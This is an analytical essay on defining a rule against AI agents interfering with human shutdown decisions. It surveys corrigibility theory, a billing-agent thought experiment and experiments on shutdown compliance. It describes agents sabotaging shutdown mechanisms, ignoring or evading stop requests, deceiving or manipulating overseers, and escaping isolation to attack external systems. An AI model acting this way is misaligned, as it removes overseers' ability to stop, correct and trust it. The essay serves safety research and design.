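# Specifying a constraint against interfering with human shutdown decisions

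## The shutdown button and the rule against interfering with it

An AI agent is a system that takes actions in pursuit of an objective, such as keeping a firm's accounts in order. The people who run an agent usually want to be able to stop it. One way to keep that ability is to give the agent a non-interference constraint, which is a rule against interfering with the decision to shut it down or with carrying out that decision. The agent's overseer is the person or group with the authority to make the decision. An agent that locks its overseer out of the server room has clearly interfered. But an agent that does its job well also makes its overseer less likely to shut it down, and the rule should not forbid good work. The rule therefore needs a definition of "interfere", and researchers have proposed several.

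### Why an agent may gain by staying on

The case for such a rule is that having a goal can give a machine a reason to avoid being switched off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A machine sent to get coffee fails if someone switches it off, so the errand itself gives it a reason to stay on. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) stress in *The Off-Switch Game* that this reason requires no built-in survival instinct. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) generalise the point in *Corrigibility* to agents that maximise the average value of a utility function, a numerical score over outcomes. For almost any such function, the agent has an incentive to prevent its own shutdown because it can score higher by continuing.

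Let *p* be the probability that the overseer presses the shutdown button, and let *v* and *c* be the values that the agent's own objective assigns to carrying on and to shutting down. The agent's expected score is (1 − *p*)*v* + *pc*, so an act that lowers *p* by δ raises the score by δ(*v* − *c*). With *v* = 100 and *c* = 0, cutting *p* from 20% to 5% adds 15 to the score, and the agent will do it if it loses less than 15 in the process. Rewarding shutdown more generously does not fix this, because once *c* exceeds *v* the agent gains by getting itself switched off, if necessary by behaving badly enough to alarm people. Soares and colleagues prove both results in a small model where the agent acts, the programmers press the button or do not, and the agent acts again. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) extends the result to a wider class of agents than expected-utility maximisers, and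 shows that the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up now to control the button later.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a well-known exception, in which a robot is unsure what its human wants. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait while she decides whether to stop it. Suppose the robot puts even odds on the plan being worth +10 or −6 to her. Acting at once is worth 2 on average and switching off is worth 0, but waiting is worth 5, since a rational human lets the good plan run and stops the bad one. The robot therefore benefits from keeping its off switch working. This result depends heavily on her judgement, though. If the robot is already certain what she wants, any chance that she will err makes waiting the worse choice. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, add that a robot may ignore her instructions if it starts with inaccurate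 beliefs about her values, which is when she most needs it to follow them.

Philosophers have also questioned whether staying on would serve "almost any goal". Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds at least some truth in the claim that power, including the power that comes with survival, is useful for most goals. But Tarsney doubts that the claim predicts much, because one often cannot rank an agent's options by the power they confer without knowing its goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that an agent may have many goals at once, and that respect for human wishes could be among them. Learning that its overseer wants it off also gives an agent some reason to think that carrying on would end badly. Thorstad aims these objections at arguments that AI threatens human existence, and they have force there. But a rule against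 interference needs much less support, since it is worth having if agents on ordinary tasks sometimes stand to gain by staying on.

### Why a working button is not enough

The obvious remedy is a button that stops the agent whenever someone presses it. This is enough for some systems, such as Thornley's example of MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind that has no information about its operators' ability to switch it off and no way to prevent them. But an agent that can model its own situation, send messages, run code and copy itself to other servers could interfere. According to Soares and colleagues, it might, for example, disable the shutdown code, physically block the button, manipulate the programmers into not pressing it, or build new agents that have no button. Manipulating the programmers would prevent a shutdown even though the button still works.

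Soares and colleagues therefore ask for a good deal more than a button. They call an agent "corrigible" if it cooperates with its makers' attempts to correct it, and they set at least four requirements:

1. It must tolerate, and preferably assist, the programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It must not attempt to manipulate or deceive the programmers.
3. It should tend to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons if they break, or at least notify the programmers of the breakage.
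4. It must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it creates new systems or modifies itself.

Thornley works with a narrower task, the shutdown problem, which is to design an agent that (1) shuts down when someone presses the shutdown button, (2) does not try to prevent or cause a button press, and (3) otherwise pursues goals competently. The third condition rules out solving the problem with an agent too weak to resist anyone. The agent is no longer required to repair a broken button. Thorstad would also drop the ban on causing a press, arguing that an agent whose actions are heading for catastrophe may do well to encourage its own shutdown.

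The 2015 list uses the verb "attempt" and the 2024 list uses "try", but neither specifies which acts count. For their proof, Soares and colleagues consider a manipulative act that makes the agent do worse by its ordinary objective and lowers the chance that the button is pressed. They warn that this description is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. For example, an agent might take extra trouble to make sure that a new subagent will accept shutdown, and programmers who notice this might become less inclined to press the button. The agent would then have lowered the chance of a press without manipulating anyone.

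### From act to request to shutdown

Some notation from Carey and Everitt keeps the parts of the problem separate. The agent acts; the overseer makes or does not make a request, *H*; the agent responds; and then it either stops or carries on, *S*. *H* = 0 means that the overseer requests shutdown, and *H* = 1 that she does not. *S* = 0 means that the agent actually stops, together with any agents it has created. The chain runs

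act → *H* → response → *S*,

and an agent can disturb it in two places. It can change the chance that *H* = 0, or it can keep *H* = 0 from leading to *S* = 0.

Carey and Everitt use an operation from the theory of causation, written do(*H* = 0), to examine the link from request to shutdown by itself. In their model, a function computes each variable from its causes. For instance, the overseer's request, *H*, depends on what she has read and what she wants. The operation do(*H* = 0) deletes the function for *H*, sets the request to "shut down", and leaves the other functions unchanged.

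This is different from watching what happens on the occasions when she does ask. Imagine an agent that has charmed its overseer so thoroughly that she never asks, and that would ignore her if she did. Nobody will ever catch it disobeying, because *H* = 0 never occurs. Setting *H* to 0 by intervention exposes it. Carey and Everitt accordingly define obedience as

P(*S* = 0 | do(*H* = 0)) = 1.

In words, if a shutdown request arrives, even in a situation where none would have come, the agent stops with certainty.

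Experimenters can test this link on current models in much the same way. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) cut off recorded agent sessions partway, inserted a shutdown request and recorded what the model did next. They ran 63,000 tests on seven models. The overall non-compliance rate was 0.8% on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks and 1.4% on sessions with real developers. Qwen 3.8 27B, a model whose weights are public, had the highest rate, 11.7% on the command-line tasks. Four models had rates of 1.1% or lower in all three settings.

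The models could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from the trusted operator, and some confirmed this but still did not stop. In 12% to 26% of the non-compliant responses, depending on the task set, the model put the task ahead of the request. This fits the coffee argument, although a model's stated reason need not be the cause of its behaviour. In other responses, the model called the request suspicious or pointed out that the work was nearly finished.

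These low rates measure only the link from *H* to *S*, not the link from the agent's act to *H*. Biyani and colleagues inserted the request themselves, so the models had no chance to prevent it by slanting a report or distracting an operator.

### The billing agent

This example and its numbers are invented. An agent runs a firm's billing. Every evening its overseer, a supervisor, reads a report on the day's work and decides whether to press a button that stops the agent. Tonight's report shows an error. If the agent behaves ordinarily, there is a 20% chance that she will press the button. Here are six things the agent might do.

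| Act | What the agent does | Chance that she presses (*H* = 0) | Chance that it stops (*S* = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | Ordinary conduct | 20% | 20% |
| A | Cuts the button's cable | 20% | 0% |
| B | Deletes the error from the report | 5% | 5% |
| C | Truthfully explains that the error is harmless | 12% | 12% |
| D | Fixes the error | 2% | 2% |
| E | Stays silent about a second fault that she cannot see | 20% (60% if it told her) | 20% (60% if it told her) |
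| F | Forwards a routine query that happens to keep her busy | 10% | 10% |

The agent stops whenever she presses the button, unless it has cut the cable. The last two columns therefore differ only in row A, where her decision is the same as it would have been otherwise but has no effect.

How much an act changes the probability of a button press is a poor guide to whether the act looks wrong. Fixing the error lowers the probability by 18 percentage points, more than any other act in the table, and fixing errors is presumably what the firm pays for. Deleting the error lowers it by 15 points. Forwarding the routine query lowers it by 10, more than the honest explanation does, though the agent may not have been thinking about the button. Staying silent about the second fault leaves the probability the same as under ordinary conduct, but 40 points lower than if the agent had told the truth.

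### A constraint, a goal and a penalty

Designers could build a concern about interference into an agent in more than one way, and the agent's behaviour would depend on which they chose. McNaughton and Rawling (2011), in *Deontological ethics*, describe a constraint as a moral restriction that may require a person not to maximise the good. Some philosophers consider such restrictions absolute, while others would allow people to break them to avert a catastrophe. A non-interference constraint is absolute and removes interfering acts from the agent's options, whatever their benefits.

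A goal works differently from a constraint, even when both concern the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* illustrates this with killing. Under Nozick's constraint, a person may not kill one innocent even if that is the only way to stop someone else from killing three. Someone whose goal was to minimise killings would kill the one. Suppose the billing agent could stop two other agents from cutting their cables, but only by deleting the error from its own report. If its goal were to make interference rare, it would delete the error. If deletion counts as interference, an agent under a constraint would leave the report alone, and the other two would cut their cables. The overseer accepts that loss in return for knowing that no calculation of benefits will lead her own agent to tamper with her decision. The third of the 2015 requirements,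 on repairing broken safety measures, is harder to state as a constraint because the agent must act to meet it.

A penalty makes the forbidden act less attractive without ruling it out, so any fixed penalty fails once the stakes are high enough. If carrying on is worth 100 to the billing agent and shutdown is worth nothing, deleting the error gains it 15, and a penalty of 20 deters it. If carrying on is worth 1,000, the gain is 150, and the agent deletes the error despite the penalty. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, respond by giving the shutdown instruction lexical priority. The agent compares its options on that instruction first and considers the value of its tasks only to break ties, so no amount of task value can outweigh the instruction.

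Soares and colleagues also object to penalties for a reason that a larger penalty does not address. An agent that still gains by misleading its programmers has a reason to search for ways of affecting their beliefs that fall outside the penalty's definition of deception. Soares and colleagues compare the scheme to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. They would rather build an agent with no such incentive. Indifference methods attempt this by adjusting the objective so that the agent gains nothing by changing the probability that the button is pressed.

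The same search can find gaps in a constraint. If the agent still does better by staying on, it gains from any act that makes a button press less likely and that the definition of interference doesn't cover. A broad enough definition closes those gaps, but it also counts repairing the billing error as interference.

The rule should surely exclude cutting the cable, but which of the other five acts it excludes depends on what counts as interference. If interference means only tampering with the shutdown mechanism, the rule excludes none of them. If it also includes misleading the people who decide, the rule excludes deleting the error and perhaps the silence. If any effect on the chance of shutdown is enough, the rule also excludes the honest explanation, the repair and the routine query. If interference depends on the agent's aim, nobody can classify the query without knowing why the agent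 forwarded it.

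## The view that interference means tampering with the shutdown mechanism

On the narrowest view, an agent interferes with shutdown only if it breaks the link between the overseer's request (*H*) and the agent's stopping (*S*). Other rules can deal with any effect the agent has on the chance that *H* = 0. Cutting the billing agent's cable clearly counts as interference. Ignoring the signal when it arrives also counts, because the link then fails inside the agent.

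This view makes interference practical to test for. An engineer can inspect a cable, or press the button during a drill and see whether the agent stops. She does not need to know what the supervisor would have decided with better information, or whether stopping would have been wise. Experimenters can also detect tampering without a theory of what models ought to value. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes more than 100,000 trials in which Schlatter and colleagues tested whether thirteen models would allow a shutdown before they had finished a task. Some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs, even when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown.

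### How clear "shut down when told" is

Benavoli and colleagues, who would rank the shutdown instruction above every task, argue that it works better as an absolute rule than most moral instructions do. People disagree about what being helpful, honest or harmless requires in a given situation. Even "do not kill" involves uncertainty, because every car journey carries some small chance of killing someone. A robot that put this rule above everything else might refuse to drive to get coffee. "Shut down when told" requires one response to one signal, and designers can work out the consequences beforehand. For example, when an aircraft's autopilot switches off, a qualified pilot is there to fly.

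The comparison is fair, but "when told" doesn't specify who gives the instruction. Biyani and colleagues also sent their shutdown messages as plain text, without the signature that models could check in the main tests. On the command-line tasks, Qwen's non-compliance rate rose from 11.7% to 47.5%, and the rate for Anthropic's Fable 5 rose from zero to 23%. The researchers then planted shutdown requests in files and query results that the models read as they worked, where the right response was to carry on. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of the 32 requests and Grok 4.6 for 15, while Fable 5 stopped for one and Qwen for none. Without a way to identify the sender, most of the models that reliably stopped for their operator were also easy for a stranger to stop.

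Perez recounts a case outside the laboratory in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match its owner's. The shutdown mechanism therefore includes the means of identifying the overseer. If the billing agent deleted the supervisor from the list of people whose requests count, the button would be as useless as if the agent had cut its cable.

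### Requests that never come

Suppose the billing agent runs seven days a week, but the supervisor does not work on Fridays and never presses the button then. The agent disconnects the cable every Friday morning and reconnects it at midnight. It has never ignored a request. Carey and Everitt call such an agent obedient "on distribution", a condition they write as

P(*S* ≠ 0, *H* = 0) = 0.

The constraint is that the agent never carries on when the overseer requests shutdown. The agent can satisfy it by obeying requests or by making sure that none arrives.

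Obedience proper, P(*S* = 0 | do(*H* = 0)) = 1, is stricter because it also covers requests that the overseer would never have made. If the request falls on a day chosen at random, the Friday agent stops with probability 6/7 (about 86%), so it is not obedient. The difference matters because people often need a stop button most in situations nobody planned for. If a payment run goes wrong on a Friday and someone calls the supervisor in, the button will not work.

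Judging the six acts in the billing example by obedience gives the same result as the narrow view, because only cutting the cable would keep a request from stopping the agent. Carey and Everitt point out that a definition based on behaviour is easier to test than one based on intentions, because testers don't need to see the agent's internal workings or assume anything about its design.

Testers can still try only some of the situations that the definition covers, and a model that complies in one may not comply in another. In sessions with real developers, Biyani and colleagues found that Qwen failed to comply with 6.1% of all requests and 18.2% of those that began "Stop now, please". The failures are also easy to miss. In most non-compliant responses on the two sets of benchmark tasks, the model issued its next command without refusing or asking for a delay.

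### What has to stop

A shutdown mechanism includes the button, the signal it sends, the power supply and the program that carries out the agent's commands. How much further it extends depends on what "shutdown" means. Carey and Everitt therefore distinguish the agent's response from the shutdown event *S*. An agent may try to comply but fail, perhaps because it has created other agents that will not stop, and an overseer who pulls the plug can bring about shutdown (*S* = 0) whatever the agent decides.

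Suppose an agent balances supply and demand on an electricity grid. If shutdown ends its process at once, homes may lose power, so the overseer will hesitate to press the button. If shutdown means handing the grid to human controllers and then stopping, the agent still has work to do after the request. An agent that gains by staying on then has a reason to judge the handover unfinished.

Chemical plants present the same difficulty, because an abrupt stop can cause the leak or runaway reaction that the operator hopes to prevent. Perez explains that trained operators shut a plant down in a fixed order, following written procedures, and that an automatic system takes it to a defined safe state if a measurement crosses a threshold. Machinery standards likewise distinguish cutting power immediately from cutting it after a controlled stop. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able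 to "come to a halt in a safe state", but Perez finds it not detailed enough to settle what a safe state is. The grid's designers would have to define that themselves, and fix the steps and a time limit in advance so that the agent does not judge when the handover is complete.

A handover also needs someone who can take over. Suppose the grid agent lets the manual controls fall out of use over several years. The button still works, but pressing it would now black out a city, so no sensible overseer would press it. Carey and Everitt close this loophole with a condition they call caution,

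E[*U* | do(*S* = 0)] ≥ 0,

where *U* is the value of the outcome to the human and 0 is a neutral level. On average, then, stopping the agent must not leave people below that level. A defender of the narrow view could treat the manual controls as part of the mechanism and forbid the agent to let them decay. But to say how bad a shutdown may be, the designers need some measure of human welfare, and the narrow view was attractive partly because it seemed to do without one. The autopilot example depends on the same thing. Benavoli and colleagues say that the surrounding infrastructure must be able to handle the change to a safe state, and the clarity of their instruction rests on someone having built that infrastructure.

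Shutting down an agent may not stop the work it has delegated. Suppose the billing agent has started three copies of itself on other servers to send invoices, and has scheduled reminder emails for midnight. Ending the original process leaves all of this running. Since *S* = 0 requires the agent's creations to stop too, the agent is tampering as soon as it starts a copy that has no working button, even if nobody asks for a shutdown until months later.

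The reminder emails are harder to classify, because a scheduled email is not really an agent but still continues the agent's work. Perez argues that a clean stop must also deal with the tasks a halted system has scheduled and the instructions it has sent. It cannot mean undoing everything the agent did, since some customers will already have paid their invoices. The designers need to decide what the stop should cover, and one option is whatever still runs under the agent's credentials, meaning the passwords and keys that give it access to other systems.

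In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) requires every agent that another agent creates to meet the same shutdown conditions, and proposes to ensure this by having the new agent inherit its creator's objectives unchanged. The alternative is to inspect each new agent, but Nayebi proves that no inspection method can work in all cases. For any computer program, someone could build an agent that disables its off switch if the program ever finishes running and otherwise does nothing. A method that could always tell whether an agent will ever misbehave could then also tell whether any given program will ever finish, and computer scientists have long known that no method can do that. Inspection becomes feasible if it covers only a limited number of steps, so an overseer could in principle clear a copy for tonight's invoices.

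### Whether the agent must repair a broken button

If mice chew through the billing agent's shutdown cable, the agent has still kept a rule that says only "do not tamper", because that rule restricts only what the agent does. But the agent is no longer obedient, because obedience requires that it would stop if the overseer asked. If the agent cut the cable itself, it would both break the rule and be disobedient.

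Carey and Everitt accept the consequence. They say that an obedient agent must ensure that the request leads to shutdown, and they connect this with the repair requirement in the 2015 list. Designers cannot assume an agent will do this unprompted. Carey and Everitt note that under utility indifference, the original indifference method, an agent may have no incentive to preserve equipment it uses only during shutdown.

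Taken literally, though, obedience demands more than an agent can deliver. If lightning destroys the cable a second before the supervisor presses the button, the agent fails the condition without having done anything wrong. A duty to act on faults that the agent knows about is more reasonable, but its formulation needs care. In Nayebi's single-step model, one part of the agent's objective protects access to the off switch:

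*U*₂ = −|(chance that the switch works before the act) − (chance that it works after the act)|.

The vertical bars remove the sign of the change, so the formula gives cutting a cable and repairing it the same score. Cutting a working cable takes the chance from 1 to 0 and scores −1, as does a repair that raises it from 0 to 1. Nayebi's definition for longer interactions instead forbids the agent from disabling, hiding or pressing the switch, and from increasing the expected loss of human control compared with doing nothing. Under this definition, the agent may repair the cable but does not have to.

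Another drawback of repair is that an agent allowed to open the button's housing and rewire it could also tamper with it. Telling the supervisor that the cable is broken takes little effort and requires no such access. A workable version of the narrow view might therefore forbid tampering and require the agent to report faults, leaving repairs to people. The rule would then no longer be purely a ban, since an agent could break it by saying nothing.

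### Keeping the mechanism out of the agent's reach

Designers can also make tampering impossible instead of just forbidding it. Researchers, AI companies and government institutes who met in Singapore in May 2026 took this approach when they drew up ten principles for managing AI agents. Under their principle of interruptibility, human operators must be able to safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and the agent must be unable to tamper with the means of doing so. Developers should build the shutdown and override functions outside the agent's reasoning, as privileges of the surrounding system. The group was concerned that a capable agent might resist or get around shutdown to preserve its goals. An agent that has to apply a rule itself may find reasons for an exception, whereas cutting off its access does not depend on its reasoning.

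Perez similarly concludes from the experimental record that stopping an agent must depend on controls it cannot alter, disable or circumvent. Schlatter and colleagues found that most models became more likely to resist shutdown when the instruction to allow it moved from the user's message to the system prompt, which contains standing instructions that are supposed to take precedence. Controls that the agent cannot circumvent are available because a model only produces output. A separate program uses that output to send emails and make payments, and people can stop the program by revoking a password or closing a connection, whatever the model writes.

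Such barriers can fail. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate during a test. Agents then reached the open internet, and about 700 of them compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. A rule that the agent itself follows is therefore worth having as a second line of defence, especially where the agent can find gaps its designers did not know about.

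Perez mainly argues that a stop is a legal institution as well as a device. A working stop depends on what people can physically interrupt, who may order the interruption, what evidence justifies it and whose knowledge counts. Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 reported incidents of harm from AI and kept 1,213 for analysis. In roughly 80% of these, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, people mostly lacked the technical capacity to intervene in cases involving physical harm or agents. For informational, economic and social harms, the gap was mostly legal or institutional, because no one had clear authority to act.

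This account is broader than the narrow view. An agent can leave every switch alone and still corrupt the evidence people use to decide whether to shut it down, and Perez treats that as part of what makes agents hard to stop. Stopping even a simple machine depends on someone deciding to do it. In February 2026, a man became trapped in an escalator at a station near Boston. The stop button was marked and nobody had tampered with it, but riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing it. He died ten days later.

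### What the view permits, and the reply from honesty

Of the six things the billing agent might do, the narrow view forbids only cutting the cable (A). It rightly permits the honest explanation (C) and the repair of the billing error (D), and it permits the routine query (F). But it also lets the agent delete the error from the report (B) and keep silent about the second fault (E).

These permissions weaken the rule considerably. Suppose again that the agent's objective gives 100 to carrying on and nothing to shutdown, so that ordinary conduct scores 80 on average. Cutting the cable would add 20 and deleting the error would add 15, so an agent that obeys the narrow rule can still get three-quarters of the gain from tampering. Staying silent about the second fault is worth even more, because telling the supervisor would lower the agent's average score from 80 to 40.

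Defenders can reply that these acts are wrong because they are dishonest, and that a separate rule should deal with dishonesty. There is a good case for this division, since engineers can test the two rules separately and an honesty rule would protect customers and colleagues as well as the overseer. Nayebi develops this idea by giving the agent five objectives in order of priority: deferring to the human, preserving access to the off switch, telling the truth, avoiding large or irreversible effects, and doing its task.

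The weights on these objectives, α₁ to α₅, keep the lower ones from outvoting the higher ones. The truth term is +1 if every statement the agent makes is true and −1 otherwise, so a lie costs 2α₃. The most that a lie could gain on the two lower-ranked terms is α₄ + 2*B*α₅, where *B* is a cap on the value of any task. Nayebi therefore requires

α₃ > ½α₄ + *B*α₅,

which makes a lie a losing choice however well it serves the task. A fixed penalty fails when the stakes can grow without limit, and the cap removes that possibility. If the agent learns its objectives imperfectly, the guarantee weakens, but Nayebi shows that the chance of a violation stays below a limit proportional to the errors.

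The definition of truthfulness is weak because it covers only what the agent says. An agent that stays silent about the second fault makes no false statement and gets the full score. An agent that deletes the error may also get the full score. If the report is a list of the day's transactions and problems, and the agent removes one line, every remaining line is still true. The deletion is a lie only if the report is presented as complete. If the firm heads each report "all known faults", the deletion makes the report false, and so does silence about the second fault, provided the agent knows about it. The honesty rule then works, but only because somebody decided what the supervisor needed to be told.

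A general duty to disclose would avoid the need for such headings, but it would need a limit, since no supervisor can read everything a billing agent knows. The natural limit is to require only what bears on her decision to let the agent continue. A rule with that limit protects the shutdown decision itself, so the defender has reintroduced a wider idea of interference and called it honesty. Disclosure also wouldn't deal with sincere threats, since an agent that sincerely warned the supervisor it would scramble the accounts before she could stop it would be telling the truth.

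Nayebi's proof that the human benefits on average does not fill the gap. It assumes vigilance, meaning that the overseer requests shutdown whenever, based on what she knows, stopping looks better than continuing. The supervisor who doesn't know about the second fault can meet that condition and still leave the agent running.

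## The view that interference includes misleading the people who decide

On a wider view, an agent interferes with a shutdown decision if it tampers with the shutdown mechanism or corrupts how the overseer decides. If she leaves the agent running because it deceived her, threatened her or withheld facts she needed, the decision is not really her own.

Medical ethicists reason similarly about consent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), they widely hold that manipulation undermines a patient's consent to treatment, but they agree far less about which influences are manipulative. Designers face the same difficulty when they write a rule against misleading overseers. They can list the forbidden means of influence, or they can set a standard for the overseer's decision and hold the agent to it.

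### Lies, selective truth, silence and charm

Lying is the easiest of the forbidden means to define. Carson, in *Lying, deception, and related concepts*, argues that every reasonable definition requires an insincere statement, one that the speaker believes to be false or does not believe to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* explains that, under this condition, nobody can lie by failing to make a statement. Fallis, in *Lying and omissions*, allows that silence may be a lie where the audience can take it as a message. For example, the supervisor could take silence about a fault as a message if the firm headed the report "all known faults".

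Deception covers more than lying. Carson defines it roughly as intentionally causing someone to have false beliefs. The philosopher Joseph Ellin, quoted in *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying*, includes misleading true statements, actions that convey a false impression, and deliberately withholding information so that someone draws a false conclusion. Deleting the billing error is deception on this account even if every remaining line is true, because the supervisor concludes that the day went smoothly.

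Silence about the second fault is harder to classify. It keeps a false belief in place if the supervisor assumes there are no other faults, but if she has never thought about it, she only lacks a true belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008) notes that philosophers dispute whether deception must aim to create false beliefs or can consist in keeping people from true ones.

AI researchers have adapted these definitions. In *AI Deception* (2023), Park, Goldstein and colleagues define deception as systematically inducing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. Their definition does not mention intention, which helps with systems whose intentions are in dispute. But it requires the deception to be systematic, and a shutdown rule also has to cover a single deleted line. A later survey, also called *AI Deception* (2025), describes systems that induce false beliefs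 to benefit themselves. An agent that hid the error only to spare its supervisor worry might not fit that description, although the supervisor would be just as badly informed.

Manipulation is the least settled of these concepts. Philosophers usually distinguish it from both coercion and rational persuasion, and one influential account equates it with hidden influence, which the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. An objection raised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that nagging and guilt trips are manipulative even though they are obvious. A billing agent that reminded its supervisor every hour how many suppliers would go unpaid if she stopped it would likewise be hiding nothing. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) treats covertness as one of four dimensions of manipulation, along with incentives, intent and harm.

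Even accurate information can manipulate through selection and framing. Some evidence suggests that patients more readily choose an operation when told it has a 90% survival rate than when told it has a 10% fatality rate, although the two figures are equivalent. Some framing is unavoidable, but that does not excuse every choice of framing. In the encyclopedia's analogy, passengers in a crowded subway car cannot help bumping into each other, but a man who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door is still to blame. Similarly, the need to put something first in a report does not excuse an agent that chooses the order to discourage people from pressing the shutdown button.

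Honest persuasion gives the overseer accurate reasons that bear on her decision and lets her weigh them, as when the billing agent explains that the error is harmless. Pleasing her can be just as innocent. If the agent fixes the error, she is pleased because the accounts have improved, and her decision is about the accounts. An agent that charmed her into wanting to please it would change only her feelings, and the encyclopedia lists this kind of charm as a manipulative tactic.

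### Vigilance as a standard for the decision

Carey and Everitt avoid most of these disputes by setting a standard for the overseer's decision. The standard is vigilance, which Nayebi's proof takes for granted: she requests shutdown whenever stopping looks better than continuing. Let *O* be what she observes, *U* again the value of the outcome to her, and *U*₀ the value it would have if the agent stopped. She is vigilant if

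E[*U* | *O*] < E[*U*₀ | *O*] implies *H* = 0.

The person overseeing the agent may also press the button when she doesn't need to. If she pressed it every evening, she would be vigilant regardless of what she knew, but she would get little work out of the agent. Carey and Everitt note that the more she knows about what the agent will do, the less often she has to press the button.

The averages in this condition depend on the agent's actual policy, including how it writes its reports. Suppose the billing has a serious fault on 20% of days. Continuing is worth +10 to the firm on a sound evening and −50 on a faulty one, and stopping is always worth 0. If the agent reports faults, a vigilant supervisor stops it on the faulty evenings and the firm averages 8. If the agent hides them, every report looks the same, and continuing is worth (0.8 × 10) − (0.2 × 50) = −2 on average. A vigilant supervisor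 would now have to stop the agent every evening. A supervisor who trusts the reports won't do that, however conscientious she is, so the agent has undermined her vigilance.

This standard also covers influences that involve no falsehood. If a long query keeps the supervisor from reading the report on a faulty evening and she fails to press, she has not been vigilant, whether or not the agent meant to distract her.

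An agent is "shutdown instructable" if it is obedient, ensures with probability 1 that the overseer is vigilant, and is cautious, meaning that stopping it leaves her on average no worse off than the neutral level (E[*U*₀] ≥ 0). In a comment on *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest*, one of the 2023 paper's authors illustrates caution with an agent juggling dynamite, which may obey perfectly but causes a disaster if stopped.

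The comment also explains why vigilance might be a better target than a ban on manipulation. An agent could avoid all manipulation and still leave its overseer unable to tell that she is in danger, perhaps because its work is too complicated for her to follow. Anyone who relies on a ban has to show that an unmanipulated overseer will give adequate instructions, whereas vigilance requires adequate instructions directly.

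The drawback of this view is that it makes the agent responsible for something it only partly controls. Carey and Everitt stress that shutdown instructability is a property of the agent and the human together, so an agent may have it with an attentive supervisor and lose it when an inattentive one takes over.

### Why a shutdown-instructable agent is beneficial

Carey and Everitt prove that an agent meeting the three conditions leaves the human at or above the neutral level on average. The proof divides everything the overseer might observe into two groups.

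1. In some cases, stopping is better on average than continuing. A vigilant overseer requests shutdown, and an obedient agent stops. The outcome is therefore worth exactly what stopping is worth.
2. In all other cases, her observations do not make stopping better on average. The outcome is therefore worth at least as much as stopping, whether or not she presses the button.

Whatever she observes, then, she does at least as well on average as if the agent had stopped. Weighting each possible observation *o* by its probability gives

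E[*U*] = Σ P(*o*) E[*U* | *o*] ≥ Σ P(*o*) E[*U*₀ | *o*] = E[*U*₀] ≥ 0,

where the last step is caution. In the billing example, stopping is always worth 0 and the honest agent averages 8.

The theorem guarantees only that the average is not negative. The agent may still do worse than it could, and things may still go badly on a particular evening.

### Whether the overseer could change her mind

An agent might serve its overseer well and still leave her without control. Carey and Everitt illustrate this with a chatbot that can influence whether a user asks it to stop and can also ignore her request. Suppose it manipulates her into giving the wrong instruction and then does the opposite of what she says. The two distortions cancel out, so the chatbot stops when her values favour stopping. Carey and Everitt call such an agent "shutdown aligned", even though it doesn't reach the right result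 by following her instruction.

One way to test whether an overseer has control is to ask what would happen if she wanted something else. The test covers a given range of values she might have and how her behaviour would change with each. An agent is non-obstructive over that range if, in every case, its policy would be worth at least as much to her on average as shutting it down. The manipulative chatbot fails because, if the user came to care only about being obeyed, its policy would be worth −1 to her and shutdown would be worth 0.

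Alex Turner suggested that non-obstruction is the underlying reason to want corrigible systems, and Michael Dennis suggested that corrigibility might be the only way to achieve it. Carey and Everitt partly confirm the conjecture by proving that an agent is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change of values and behaviour that preserves vigilance. A change preserves vigilance if the overseer remains vigilant in every situation where she was vigilant before.

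For one direction, suppose we change what a vigilant overseer of an obedient agent wants. She is still vigilant, because the theorem considers only changes that keep her so. The agent still stops on request, because setting *H* = 0 by intervention overrides whatever would otherwise determine whether she presses. By the argument from the previous proof, she then does at least as well as under shutdown.

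For the other direction, suppose the agent would disobey in some situation, or the human would fail to press the button when she should. We can then choose values that make this failure as bad as we like. Under those values the policy does worse than shutdown, so the agent obstructs her. The paper also requires certainty for this reason, because even a small chance of a bad enough failure can outweigh any amount of good work.

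The theorem is limited because it covers only vigilance-preserving changes. A supervisor whose priorities shift may start paying less attention to billing, and the theorem gives no guarantee in that case.

### The constrained-optimisation algorithm

Carey and Everitt turn their definition into an algorithm. Let *R* be the agent's score for its task, and let *C* be 0 when the overseer is vigilant and 1 otherwise. The algorithm chooses the policy with the highest average *R* among those that satisfy

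P(*C* = 0) = 1,

P(*S* = 0 | do(*H* = 0)) = 1,

E[*U*₀] ≥ 0.

If any policy satisfies these constraints, the algorithm returns a shutdown-instructable one. Earlier algorithms do this only under strong assumptions. Indifference methods, for instance, rely on the assumption that an agent with nothing to gain from changing the request will also keep its overseer properly informed.

Some policy satisfies the constraints whenever the agent can switch itself off immediately without harm. An agent that always stops is obedient, and its overseer is trivially vigilant because she never lets it continue when she shouldn't. If the billing agent's supervisor ignores her reports, the agent might have to switch itself off or find a way to make her pay attention.

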